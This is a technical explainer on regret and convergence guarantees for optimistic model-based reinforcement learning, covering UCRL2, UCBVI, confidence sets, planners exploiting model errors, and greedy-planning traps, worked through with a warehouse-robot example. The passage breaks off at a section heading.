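# Regret and convergence guarantees for optimistic model-based reinforcement learning

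## What do optimistic model-based learning and regret mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it tries to collect as much reward as it can. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also estimates what each action leads to and uses this estimate, called a model, to plan its actions. Model-free methods learn directly from experience which actions bring the most reward. Optimistic model-based learning is a family of algorithms in which the agent plans as if its environment were the most favorable one consistent with its data. Regret is the usual measure of how much reward the agent gives up while it learns.

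### The learning loop and its vocabulary

A robot learning to carry parcels around an unfamiliar warehouse might start by driving for a while and recording every transition, which consists of where it was, what it did and where it ended up. It then fits a model to these records, finds the best way to drive according to the model, and drives that way. It adds the new transitions to its records and repeats the process.

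The standard mathematical model of the warehouse is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of S states, A actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A state might be the robot's position and whether it is carrying a parcel. "Markov" means that how the robot reached its current state doesn't affect what happens next.

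A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action in every state, such as "in aisle 3 with a parcel, turn left". An *episode* is one run from a fresh start, such as a working shift, and the *horizon* H is the number of steps in it. After K episodes the agent has taken T = HK steps. The *return* is the total reward of an episode. For example, twelve deliveries at one point each and three collisions at minus two points each give a return of 6. Because returns depend partly on chance, theorists compare policies by their expected return, also called their *value*. The optimal policy has the highest value.

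Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, also describe settings in which the agent runs without end instead of in episodes, and its performance is measured by either a discounted sum of rewards or the long-run average reward per step. For the average-reward setting, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the *diameter* D. It is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. If the robot's longest such trip takes 40 steps on average, D = 40, but if the floor has a pit with no way out, D is infinite. The diameter matters because an agent that tries a poor action may need up to D steps on average to return to states with good rewards.

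The model can be as simple as a table of frequencies. Suppose the robot has crossed a wet patch 20 times and slipped twice. The estimated probability of slipping is 10%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. After 2,000 crossings and 200 slips, the estimate is still 10%, but the interval has shrunk to roughly 9% to 11%. A *confidence set* extends this idea to the whole model. It contains every MDP whose probabilities and rewards are within some margin of the observed frequencies, and the margins are wide enough that the set includes the true MDP with high probability.

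The robot's *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data, shrank between the twentieth crossing and the two-thousandth. The slipping is noise, and it will continue at one crossing in ten however long the robot practices. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) observe in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* that most practical algorithms separate epistemic uncertainty from noise when they fit a model, but average over both when they plan. In this approach, called *greedy planning*, the agent picks the policy that looks best on average across its models, without favoring plans whose outcomes are uncertain.

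### Why a planner finds the model's errors

A policy π has a true expected return J(π) and a model-predicted return Ĵ(π), and the model's error is e(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π). A planner picks the policy with the largest Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π), so it can pick a policy because the policy is good or because the model overestimates its return.

This happens even with an unbiased model. Suppose 100 policies each have a true return of 10, and the model's errors on them are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest predicted return will be about 12.5, but the agent will get 10 when it runs that policy. With 10,000 such policies, the highest prediction rises to nearly 14 while the true return is still 10, so a more thorough search widens the gap. If the policies' true returns differ, the search can also choose a bad policy over a good one because the model's error happens to favor it.

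Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in world models, neural networks that predict how a scene will change under a sequence of actions. One task was to move through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 that the model predicted would end closest to the goal, sampled again around those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. After every round, they executed the current plan in the simulator. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. On 122 of the 148 problems, the plan from at least one round succeeded, but on 64 of those the plan from round 30 failed.

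The door task was among the worst cases, partly because position labels in the training data disagreed with the images. Six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner lost at most 8% of the problems that the search had solved along the way. The size of the effect therefore varies widely in practice and depends on the kind of errors the model has.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses *exploitable* in a stricter sense. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true environment. On the set of all policies that may change from step to step, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or unless the model or the environment rates them all equal. The paper proves a similar result for large sets of fixed policies. These results are limited because the policies in an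 inverted pair may differ only slightly in value and may be far from the policy a planner would choose. But they show that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that a model will rank every pair correctly.

Running a plan inside the learned model is therefore an unreliable way to check its safety. For example, if a robot's model represents a stairwell as flat floor, the planner may find a shortcut across it. An engineer who simulates the shortcut in the same model will see the robot arrive undamaged, because the simulation contains the same error that made the shortcut attractive. The model's accuracy on ordinary routes offers little reassurance, since the planner chose this route partly because of the error.

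Experiments support this. For problems that the planner had solved at some point, Tian and colleagues looked for a score that would separate later failing plans from working ones. On the door task, the model's own predicted cost scored 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of several novelty measures computed from the predicted states reached 0.56 on that task and 0.63 on a task with a robot arm.

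### Two responses

One response is to penalize any plan that enters regions with little data, which makes sense when the agent can learn only from a fixed dataset. The other is to explore those regions by carrying out the plan that looks best and using any errors it reveals to correct the model.

The plain greedy loop already does some exploration. When the model overrates a plan, the agent tries it, gets less reward than predicted, and uses the new data to lower the estimate. Underestimates are harder to correct, because an agent that underrates a good plan never tries it and so never collects the data that would show the mistake. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) identifies exploration as what the loop lacks. Curi and colleagues, for example, tested several algorithms on swinging a pendulum upright and penalized every movement. With a high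 enough penalty, the greedy policy left the pendulum hanging, because under the average of its models the swing did not seem worth the penalty.

*Optimism* fixes this by scoring each policy with the highest return that any model in the confidence set allows. The learner then tries policies that could be excellent given the data so far. Some of them fail in the real environment, and regret measures the return lost by trying them.

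### Regret, and what "sublinear" means

Let V* be the expected return of the optimal policy and V^πₖ that of the policy the agent ran in episode k, both from the state in which the episode began. The *regret* after K episodes is the sum of the gaps:

Regret(K) = (V* − V^π₁) + (V* − V^π₂) + … + (V* − V^π_K).

If the best possible policy earns 10 points a shift on average and the robot's policies for its first three shifts have expected returns of 4, 7 and 9, its regret is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. Because regret is defined by expected returns, luck during a shift doesn't change that shift's regret. A crash under the optimal policy adds nothing, while a reckless policy adds its full gap even when nothing goes wrong.

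An agent that never improves loses about the same amount in every episode, and its regret grows in proportion to K. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than that, so that the average loss per episode, Regret(K)/K, tends to zero. Most of the bounds in this field grow like √K. Take a regret of 50√K:

| Episodes K | Total regret 50√K | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
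| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.05 |

With a hundred times as many episodes, the average regret per episode falls by a factor of ten, while the total rises tenfold. Researchers call such algorithms "no-regret" because the average approaches zero, but the name is misleading, since the total may grow without limit.

Under a sublinear regret bound, an agent can still have a very bad episode late in the run, provided that such episodes become rare enough. How rare they must be can be calculated by converting the regret into a count of bad episodes. The bound may also be uninformative at the start. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent can lose at most 1 per episode, so its regret over K episodes is at most K. A bound of 50√K is smaller than K only once K exceeds 2,500, and until then the agent could fail in every episode without violating it.

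Chen and colleagues note that someone who wants to keep a single policy can pick one at random from the K policies the agent ran. The expected loss of that pick equals the expected average regret, so in the table above it would be 0.05 after a million episodes. The last policy will often be better, but it has no such guarantee.

### A short timeline

Upper confidence bounds date back to Lai and Robbins's 1985 work on the multi-armed bandit, a problem with actions and uncertain rewards but no changing state. Researchers later extended these bounds to MDPs.

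- 2002: Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, set out E3, which they had first presented in 1998. It was the first algorithm with a proof that it reaches near-optimal reward in an unknown MDP in a polynomial number of steps. E3 chooses explicitly between exploring and exploiting. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, removed the need to choose. Their agent assumes the maximum reward for anything it has not tried often enough and simply plans on that assumption. Programmers had long used optimism as a handy trick, and R-max came with a proof that it works.

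- 2010: UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, plans over a confidence set of MDPs. Its regret grows at most like DS√(AT), leaving out logarithmic factors, and the same paper proves that no algorithm can beat the order of √(DSAT) on every MDP. By its authors' reckoning, the older guarantees for E3 and R-max translate into regret of order T^(2/3) at best.

- 2013: Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyzed PSRL, which does without optimism. Each episode it draws one model at random from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over models given the data, and follows the policy that is optimal for that model. The regret bound is of order HS√(AT), but it is an average over environments drawn from the agent's prior, where UCRL2's bound holds for each environment separately.

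- 2020: H-UCRL, by Curi and colleagues, brought optimism to continuous control with neural-network models. The planner may choose, within the model's error bars, the outcome that suits the plan best. The proof of sublinear regret covers Gaussian processes, a class of statistical models with well-understood error bars, and does not extend to neural networks in general.

- 2024 to 2026: For episodic MDPs small enough to list in a table, Chen and colleagues credit two papers by Zhang and coauthors, from 2024 and 2025, with settling the central question. An optimistic model-based algorithm can attain the best possible worst-case rate at any sample size, where earlier proofs of optimality needed a large stock of data first. The discounted version of the problem is still not fully solved. Other current work goes beyond tables. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026)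 bounds the regret of each episode by the gap between the optimistic prediction and the true value of the policy, and *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies bounds that depend on how far the best action is ahead of the rest.

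## How does optimism send an agent to the errors in its model?

An optimistic agent keeps following a plan that its model overrates until it has collected enough data to lower the estimate. *Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Lazaric and Pirotta) explains that if the best environment compatible with the data is the true one, acting on it causes no regret, and if it isn't, the agent learns something. The regret proofs show that an optimistic agent can lose return only at states and actions where its model is wrong, and that every visit there adds data that will correct the model.

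### Two routes

A robot can deliver parcels by two routes, and each trip returns between 0 and 1. Route A returns 0.5 on average, which the robot's model predicts correctly. Route B returns only 0.3 on average, but the model at first predicts 0.9, so the robot takes B.

After n trips along B, the robot can put an interval around its average observed return. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent observations is likely to stray from the true mean, gives the interval a half-width of √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where δ is the maximum probability that the interval misses the true mean. For δ = 0.05, the half-width is √(1.844/n). Suppose for simplicity that the observed average is always 0.3. The robot then takes B as long as 0.3 + √(1.844/n) exceeds 0.5.

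| Trips along B so far | Half-width | Highest plausible return of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.358 | 1 (the maximum) |
| 10 | 0.429 | 0.729 |
| 25 | 0.272 | 0.572 |
| 46 | 0.2002 | 0.5002 |
| 47 | 0.1981 | 0.4981 |

After 46 trips B still looks slightly better than A, but after 47 it doesn't. By then the robot has lost 0.2 on each of 47 trips, or 9.4 in total, and it loses nothing on later trips.

A greedy robot would have done better here, because it would have seen 0.3 on the first trip, gone back to A and lost only 0.2 in total. The other 46 trips protect against the opposite case, in which B returns 0.7 on average but the first few trips go badly by chance. The greedy robot would then stay on A for good and lose 0.2 on every trip, or about 2,000 over 10,000 trips.

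The robot loses more in total from a small error than from a large one. If B returned 0.48, the robot would need 4,612 trips to rule it out and would lose 92. In general, the robot loses about 1.84/Δ on a route that is worse by Δ before dropping it. But a robot that makes only T trips can't lose more than ΔT, so very small gaps also lead to small losses. For a given T, the loss is largest when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = √(1.84/T), and is then about 1.36√T. For 10,000 trips, the worst gap is 0.014 and the loss is 136. So the √T in the regret bounds appears even with two routes and no changing state.

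### UCRL2 step by step

Jaksch and colleagues' UCRL2 algorithm applies the same rule to every state and action of an MDP at once. The agent runs indefinitely and collects rewards between 0 and 1. Initially, it knows only the states, the actions and the confidence parameter δ. It makes a new plan at the start of each epoch. Epochs vary in length and are called episodes in the original paper, although nothing resets between them.

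For each state s and action a, the agent tracks the number of times N(s,a) it has taken a in s, the average reward r̂(s,a) it received, and the fraction p̂(s′|s,a) of those times that it moved to state s′.

Then it draws its confidence set. At step t, a candidate MDP with rewards r̃ and transition probabilities p̃ belongs to the set if, at every state and action,

|r̃(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ √( 7 ln(2SAt/δ) / 2N(s,a) ), and

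Σ over s′ of |p̃(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)| ≤ √( 14 S ln(2At/δ) / N(s,a) ).

The second condition adds up the differences over all possible next states, and it is very loose at first. With 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.0 for an action that the agent has tried 1,000 times in its first 10,000 steps. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 in this sum, so the set still allows practically any distribution over next states.

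Next comes the planning. Ordinary value iteration starts with a value of zero for every state. It then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best that any action offers, counting the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. This replacement is a *backup*. In *extended value iteration*, each backup also picks the most favorable reward and the most favorable transition probabilities in the confidence set:

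u_new(s) = max over a of [ highest allowed r̃(s,a) + max over allowed p̃ of Σ p̃(s′) u(s′) ].

A simple procedure finds the inner maximum, even though there are infinitely many candidates for p̃. The planner raises the probability of the most valuable state by half the allowed distance and takes the same total away from the other states, starting with the least valuable. Suppose a shortcut has led to the depot (value 10) 60% of the time, to an aisle (value 6) 30% of the time and down a stairwell (value 0) 10% of the time, and the allowed distance is 0.4. The optimistic probabilities are 80%, 20% and 0%, and the expected value rises from 7.8 to 9.2. The plan ignores the falls because the agent doesn't yet have enough data to rule out that they were bad luck. The planner may also shift probability to a state that the agent has never reached from s, if that state is the most valuable one in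 the MDP.

One round of these backups takes on the order of S²A operations, so it is fast for a table, though not for larger model classes. The planner stops once its policy is within 1/√t of the best average reward achievable in any MDP in the set.

Finally, the agent follows that policy until its visit count for some state and action has doubled since the epoch began, which ends the epoch. The number of epochs in T steps is at most SA log₂(8T/SA), or about 1,300 in a million steps for the MDP with 20 states and 4 actions. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2020) explains why this rule helps in tasks where an agent following a bad policy may never reach its goal. The rule eventually interrupts such a policy, because some count must keep rising, but it gives a good policy enough time to work.

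UCRL2's intervals are much wider than the 95% interval in the two-route example because they have to hold at every step of the run simultaneously, while the 95% interval covers one value of n at a time. If the robot used UCRL2's reward interval and doubling rule on the same two routes, again with an observed average of 0.3, it would take route B 1,024 times and lose 205 instead of 9.4.

### Why the regret is bounded

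The argument is easiest to follow for episodes of H steps. Let π be the policy that the agent picks for one episode, V^π its true value, and Ṽ the value that the optimistic model predicts for it. The regret of the episode splits into two parts:

V* − V^π = (V* − Ṽ) + (Ṽ − V^π).

The first part is the true optimum minus the predicted value. If the true MDP lies in the confidence set, this part can't be positive, because the planner maximizes value over all policies and all MDPs in the set, including the optimal policy in the true MDP. UCRL2's intervals are wide enough that the true MDP lies outside the set at step t with probability at most δ/(15t⁶).

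That leaves Ṽ − V^π, the value that the model promised minus the value that the agent gets. Both refer to the same policy, so the gap comes only from differences between the model and the environment. At step h, the value of a state equals the reward for the policy's action plus the expected value of the next state. Subtracting this equation for the true MDP from the one for the model gives

Ṽ_h(s) − V_h(s) = [r̃ − r] + Σ (p̃ − p)(s′) Ṽ_{h+1}(s′) + Σ p(s′) [Ṽ_{h+1}(s′) − V_{h+1}(s′)],

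where r, r̃, p and p̃ all refer to state s and the action that the policy takes there. The first two terms make up the model's one-step error at s. They measure by how much it overstates the reward and the value of what comes next. The last term is the same gap one step later, averaged over where the agent really goes. Applying the equation again to that term, and so on to the end of the episode, gives the *value-difference identity*, also known as the simulation lemma:

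Ṽ − V^π = expected sum of the one-step errors along the path that the policy takes in the true environment.

An error in the model adds to the gap in proportion to how often the policy visits the place where the error occurs. Suppose the true probabilities for the shortcut are 50% depot, 30% aisle and 20% stairwell, which makes its true expected value 6.8. The optimistic model put it at 9.2, an error of 2.4. If the policy brings the robot to the shortcut in one episode out of four, the error adds 0.6 to the gap. If the policy never goes there, the error adds nothing, however large it is.

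So an optimistic agent has positive regret only if its model is wrong about somewhere its policy actually goes, and each visit there raises the count and narrows the interval. The robot may miss the shortcut by chance in a particular episode, but over many episodes, the more return it loses, the more often it visits the shortcut and collects the data that will end the loss.

The identity also holds for a greedy agent, but its V* − Ṽ can be positive. When the greedy robot stays on A although B returns 0.7, it correctly predicts a return of 0.5 for A. The one-step errors along its path are zero, so the whole loss of 0.2 per trip comes from V* − Ṽ.

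The last step is to add up the errors. After n visits to a state and action, the one-step error is at most some constant times 1/√n, because the intervals shrink at that rate. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is less than 2√N. It is 18.6 for 100 visits and 198.5 for 10,000. The T visits are spread across SA state-action pairs, and the total error is largest when they are spread evenly, which makes it of order √(SAT). Waiting for the end of an epoch before updating the counts only raises the constant from 2 to 1 + √2.

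Jaksch and colleagues carry out the same argument for an agent that runs without end, where regret is T times the best long-run average reward minus the reward the agent collects. Two more factors enter. An error in the transition probabilities matters in proportion to how much the values of the next states differ, and they can't differ by more than the diameter D. If one state were worth more than that above another, an agent in the worse state could walk over to the better one, which takes at most D steps on average and so costs at most D in missed rewards. The width of the transition interval contributes another √S. Multiplying D, √S and √(SAT) gives DS√(AT). Luck in the rewards and transitions adds terms of order D√T, and the changes of policy between epochs add D for each epoch. With all constants in place, the theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state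 and for every T > 1,

Regret(T) ≤ 34·D·S·√( A·T·log(T/δ) ).

When the best policy's average reward exceeds the next best policy's by g, another version of the regret bound grows only like D²S²A log(T)/g. It is inversely proportional to the gap, as is the 1.84/Δ for the two routes.

The constants in the main bound are large. For 20 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds T for about the first 4.7 billion steps, so it is uninformative until then. If the diameter is infinite, the theorem gives no bound.

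### Removing the excess factors

The lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues implies that further work could improve the DS√(AT) bound by a factor of at most √(DS). The √S in that factor comes from how UCRL2 measures the distance between two distributions, which is to sum the absolute differences between their probabilities. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) explain in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* that a bound on this sum has to hold for all 2^S subsets of next states, and the logarithm of 2^S puts an S under the square root.

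UCRL2B, which Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2019) analyzed in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, gives each next state its own interval, whose width depends on the observed variance. A transition that happens one time in a hundred has a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for one that happens half the time, so the leading part of its interval is about a fifth as wide. These intervals replace the √S with √Γ, where Γ is the largest number of states that any single action can lead to. Γ is small in many environments. For example, a robot that moves one square at a time can reach only a few squares with each move.

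An earlier analysis of such intervals still had the full factor D. The 2019 paper reduces it to √D by bounding the variance of the next state's value more tightly. The original proof allows the value to swing by D at every step, which would give a total variance of D²T over T steps. Swings that large can't happen at every step, and the total variance is of order DT.

For a warehouse with 100 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 40 and at most 3 next states per action, the improvements look like this, leaving out constants and logarithms:

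| Algorithm | Order of regret | Factor multiplying √T |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | 8,000 |
| Variance-based intervals, earlier analysis | D√(ΓSAT) | 1,386 |
| UCRL2B | √(DΓSAT) | 219 |
| Lower bound | √(DSAT) | 126 |

*Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) states a regret bound of order √(DSAT) for the algorithm UCRL-V, which would remove the last excess factor. UCRL-V puts a variance-based interval on the probability of every subset of next states, and the paper shows that the planner needs to check only S of these 2^S constraints. UCRL-V also ends epochs sooner than UCRL2. It adds up the relative growth of all the counts and ends the epoch once the sum reaches 1, whereas UCRL2 ends an epoch only when a single count doubles.

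It is unclear how far to trust UCRL-V's theorem. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, write that no earlier method combined the optimal rate with practical computation and no prior knowledge of the environment. The theorem would give UCRL-V all three. Their table of earlier algorithms omits UCRL-V, though they don't present the table as complete. Their own algorithm, PMEVI-DT, is the safer reference for the optimal rate.

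PMEVI-DT also replaces D with the *span*, the largest difference in long-run total reward between starting in one state and starting in another. The span never exceeds D and can be far below it, for example when part of the warehouse is hard to reach but not worth reaching. Earlier refinements tightened the confidence set, but Boone and Zhang leave it unchanged and constrain the planner instead. They estimate from the data how much the values of different states can differ, and in each backup they cap how far the optimistic expectation may rise above the empirical one.

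### Episodes, and optimism by bonus

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced UCBVI, a simpler algorithm for episodes of fixed length. It plans with the empirical transition probabilities, without a confidence set of MDPs, and adds a bonus to the reward of every action. The bonus is larger for actions that the agent has seldom tried. In the simplest version it is 7HL/√N, where H is the episode length, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and L is a logarithmic term.

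UCBVI's regret bound is smaller than UCRL2's by a factor of √S because its bonus has to cover only the error in a single number, the expected value of the next state. Since the optimal values V* are fixed, though unknown, their average over the N observed next states is an ordinary average of numbers between 0 and H, and its error is of order H/√N regardless of the number of states. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show that the values computed by UCRL2's extended value iteration are at most those computed by plain value iteration with a bonus larger by a factor of about √S, which is ten times UCBVI's bonus when there are 100 states. The agent must plan with an estimate of V*, but this adds only the product of two shrinking errors, and the extra regret is of order H²S²A, up to logarithms.

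A second version of UCBVI also removes a factor of √H by using bonuses that depend on the variance of the next state's value. These variances add up over an episode to the variance of the total return, which is at most H², whereas bounding each of the H variances separately by H² would give a total of H³. The regret falls from order H√(SAT) to √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithms once T exceeds H³S³A and SA is at least H. For 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 20 steps, T must exceed 32 billion steps.

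### Results of 2026

A rate that holds only after many steps is of limited use, and much recent work has tried to shorten this *burn-in*. In experiments, Bourel and colleagues found that UCRL2 and its variants explore for a long time before learning anything useful, even in simple environments. Their variant UCRL3 ignores transitions that the data show to be very unlikely, and its burn-in was about a tenth as long as UCRL2's.

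In theory, PMEVI-DT has a very long burn-in. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) puts it at span¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps before the algorithm reaches the optimal rate, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10 states, 2 actions and a span of 1, that is about 10⁴⁶ steps. The paper's own algorithm, FOCUS, needs span²S³A steps, or 2,000 in the same case, with the same omissions. Like UCBVI, FOCUS uses bonuses, and it limits the difference between the estimated values of any two states. If FOCUS is given the span in advance, its regret also adapts to the amount of noise in the environment, and hardly grows with T when every action has a single certain outcome.

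The √S factor has also been removed in a harder problem, where an adversary sets the losses of each episode and the agent must learn the transitions. Earlier bounds were of order HS√(AK) or H^(5/2)√(SAK). Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, reach H√(SAK), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They estimate from the data how much the model's errors distort the loss and add that estimate to the loss the algorithm minimizes, rather than accounting for the full width of a confidence set of transitions.

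In ordinary episodic problems where the transition probabilities may differ from step to step within an episode, the best possible order of regret is √(H³SAK). Every bound before *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) exceeded this order by at least some power of log K. For UCBVI, the excess is a full factor of log K, which is about 14 for a million episodes. The paper proves a bound with no log K factor when K is large enough.

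The extra logarithm came from guaranteeing optimism. UCBVI keeps Ṽ above V* at every state in every episode with high probability by including a factor in its bonus that grows with log K. This factor applies on every visit, even to states that the agent knows well. The new algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, lets the factor shrink as the visit count rises. Its predictions can then fall below the true optimum, so the regret again includes V* − Ṽ, the part that strict optimism removes.

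Zamir and colleagues show that this part stays small. If the predicted value of the next state is too low, the backup passes the shortfall to the current state, enlarged by a factor of at most 1 + 1/(4H) per step and less than 2 over a whole episode. Each shortfall is weighted by how often the optimal policy would visit the state where it arises. Together, the shortfalls add at most order √(H³SAK) to the regret, the same as the errors on the other side. An agent therefore does not need strict optimism, as long as it rarely underestimates the optimal policy's value by much.

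## Which model errors does optimism leave uncorrected?

An optimistic agent chooses policies for the return they might bring, and it corrects its model only where those policies take it. The regret proofs don't require the model to be accurate anywhere else, so an agent can earn near-optimal returns with a model that is badly wrong about much of its environment.

### What happens to each kind of error

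Suppose route A returns 0.5, as the robot's model predicts, but the model is wrong about one other route. Whether the robot corrects the error depends on the highest return the confidence set allows for that other route.

| Error | True return | Model's estimate | Highest plausible return | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | Takes the route until the data rule it out |
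| Underestimate, route still worth trying | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | Takes the route and finds that it is better |
| Underestimate, route wrongly ruled out | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Stays on A and loses 0.3 per trip |
| Error about a poor route | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | Stays on A and loses nothing |

An underestimate can be corrected even when the confidence set excludes the true model. If the set's highest estimate for the better route were 0.6, the robot would still choose that route over A, and its trips would soon raise the estimate. The error becomes permanent only when the route looks worse than A under every remaining model.

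The robot never corrects its error about the poor route, because the route isn't worth taking even under the most favorable plausible model. The robot loses no reward by leaving the error uncorrected, and an agent that investigated every such route would have more regret.

Errors can also survive on route A if they don't change its predicted return. Suppose A leads through one of two equally fast aisles, depending on traffic, and the model has their probabilities wrong. A robot that counts transitions will correct this error by driving the route, but a robot that trains its model only to predict returns may never correct it. Errors about rare events can also persist. If a forklift blocks the aisle once in a million trips, the robot can be wrong for a very long time about what happens next, and its predicted return will hardly change.

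### When the confidence set excludes the better route

The robot might wrongly rule out route B after two bad trips. B returns 0.8 on average, but the first two trips average 0.35. The model's margin of error is 0.1, so its upper bound for B is 0.45. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.96 after two trips, so the model's error bars are far too narrow.

The robot goes back to A, expects 0.5 and gets 0.5 on average. If the margin stays fixed, it never returns to B, and after 10,000 trips it has lost 3,000. Nothing it observes contradicts the model, because the model's predictions for A are correct. As with the greedy robot that stayed on A, the whole loss comes from V* − Ṽ.

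In UCRL2, an action's margin widens slowly while the action goes untried, because the margin contains the logarithm of the number of steps. This eventually brings the agent back to the action, but it can take a very long time. Suppose the robot's margin for B has UCRL2's form, shrunk by a constant factor so that it equals 0.1 at trip 100. With two routes and δ = 0.05, the margin at trip t is proportional to √ln(80t), and the cap on B reaches 0.5 only after about 7.6 million trips.

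With its proper margins, UCRL2 keeps its regret guarantee even if the confidence set occasionally excludes the true model. Jaksch and colleagues use the fact that an epoch is never longer than the number of steps before it, so a set that fails at step t adds at most t to the regret. Failures in the first T^(1/4) steps therefore add at most √T in total, and later failures are so improbable that the proof can include them in the guarantee's failure probability, δ. Over a million steps, failures in the first 31 steps add at most 1,000 to the regret.

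Narrower margins reduce average regret but make a lasting mistake more likely. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies problems with several actions and no changing state, and algorithms that explore just enough to reach the lowest possible long-run expected regret. For many common reward distributions, the probability that such an algorithm's regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a constant fraction of T. The most likely cause of high regret is that the best action does badly in its first few trials and the algorithm then rarely takes it. If the algorithm explores twice as much, the probability falls to roughly 1/x².

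*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes of rewards. It shows that two of these classes, rewards within fixed bounds and rewards with a bounded moment, lack the property that forces the 1/x tail everywhere. Large losses can therefore be rarer in some problems with these rewards.

These probabilities apply when the algorithm's noise model is correct. Fan and Glynn also analyzed an algorithm built for Gaussian rewards with a known variance. If the best action's rewards have a higher variance than the algorithm was built for, its expected regret can grow like a power of T instead of log T, and the exponent approaches 1 as the mismatch increases. An agent can get stuck in the same way if its model class cannot represent the possibility that route B is good, or if its prior gives that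 possibility no weight.

### How greedy planning gets trapped

A greedy robot can stay on A even when its confidence set is correct, because it doesn't use the set to plan. If it estimates 0.3 for B, it ignores the possibility that B returns 0.85.

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) call a model a *decoy* if its best action is not the best one in the true environment but has the expected reward that the model predicts. For example, if action A has an expected reward of 0.5 and B has 0.8, a model that predicts 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B is a decoy. The paper proves that when the learner has a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one, greedy planning has sublinear regret from any starting data if and only if the list contains no decoy.

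If there is a decoy, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each action has some probability of choosing the decoy's best action forever. This happens if the starting samples of the other actions match the decoy's predictions and the average reward of the chosen action then stays close to its true mean. The proven lower bound on this probability can be tiny, but it doesn't shrink with time, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

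Some problems have no decoys. If the robot knows that the returns of A and B add up to 1.3, it can infer from a return of 0.5 on A that B returns 0.8. Such problems are easy for any reasonable algorithm. But in most of the standard problems that Slivkins and colleagues examined, such as those where the reward is a linear function of the action, greedy planning fails on almost every instance. It does better when the reward is linear and the learner sees varied circumstances before each choice, because the changing circumstances provide varied data that the learner would otherwise have to explore to get.

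Their result also covers episodic reinforcement learning, where a decoy must match the true environment in everything the agent could observe while following the decoy's best policy. An optimistic agent escapes the decoy as long as its confidence set contains the true model, because B is worth 0.8 under the true model and A is worth only 0.5 under the decoy. If the set excludes the true model, the decoy traps the optimistic agent too.

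Control theorists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name *closed-loop identification*. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1974 paper by Mandl. He proved that an agent that always plans with the most likely model finds the true one, provided that any two candidate models differ at every state and action. Even a choice between two routes violates this condition, since two models can agree about one route and disagree about the other. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that without the condition, the estimated model is guaranteed to become correct only for the actions that the final policy takes.

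*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this biases the estimate toward models whose best policies earn less than the true optimum. To correct this, Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982 adding a bonus to each model's likelihood that grows with the reward its best policy is predicted to earn. The bonus shrinks over time, but slowly enough to keep overcoming the bias. Mete and colleagues apply this idea to DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent, by training its model to assign somewhat higher probability to high-reward outcomes. On an Atari benchmark that limits practice, the average score rose from 97% to 153% of a human reference score.

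### Low regret without an accurate model

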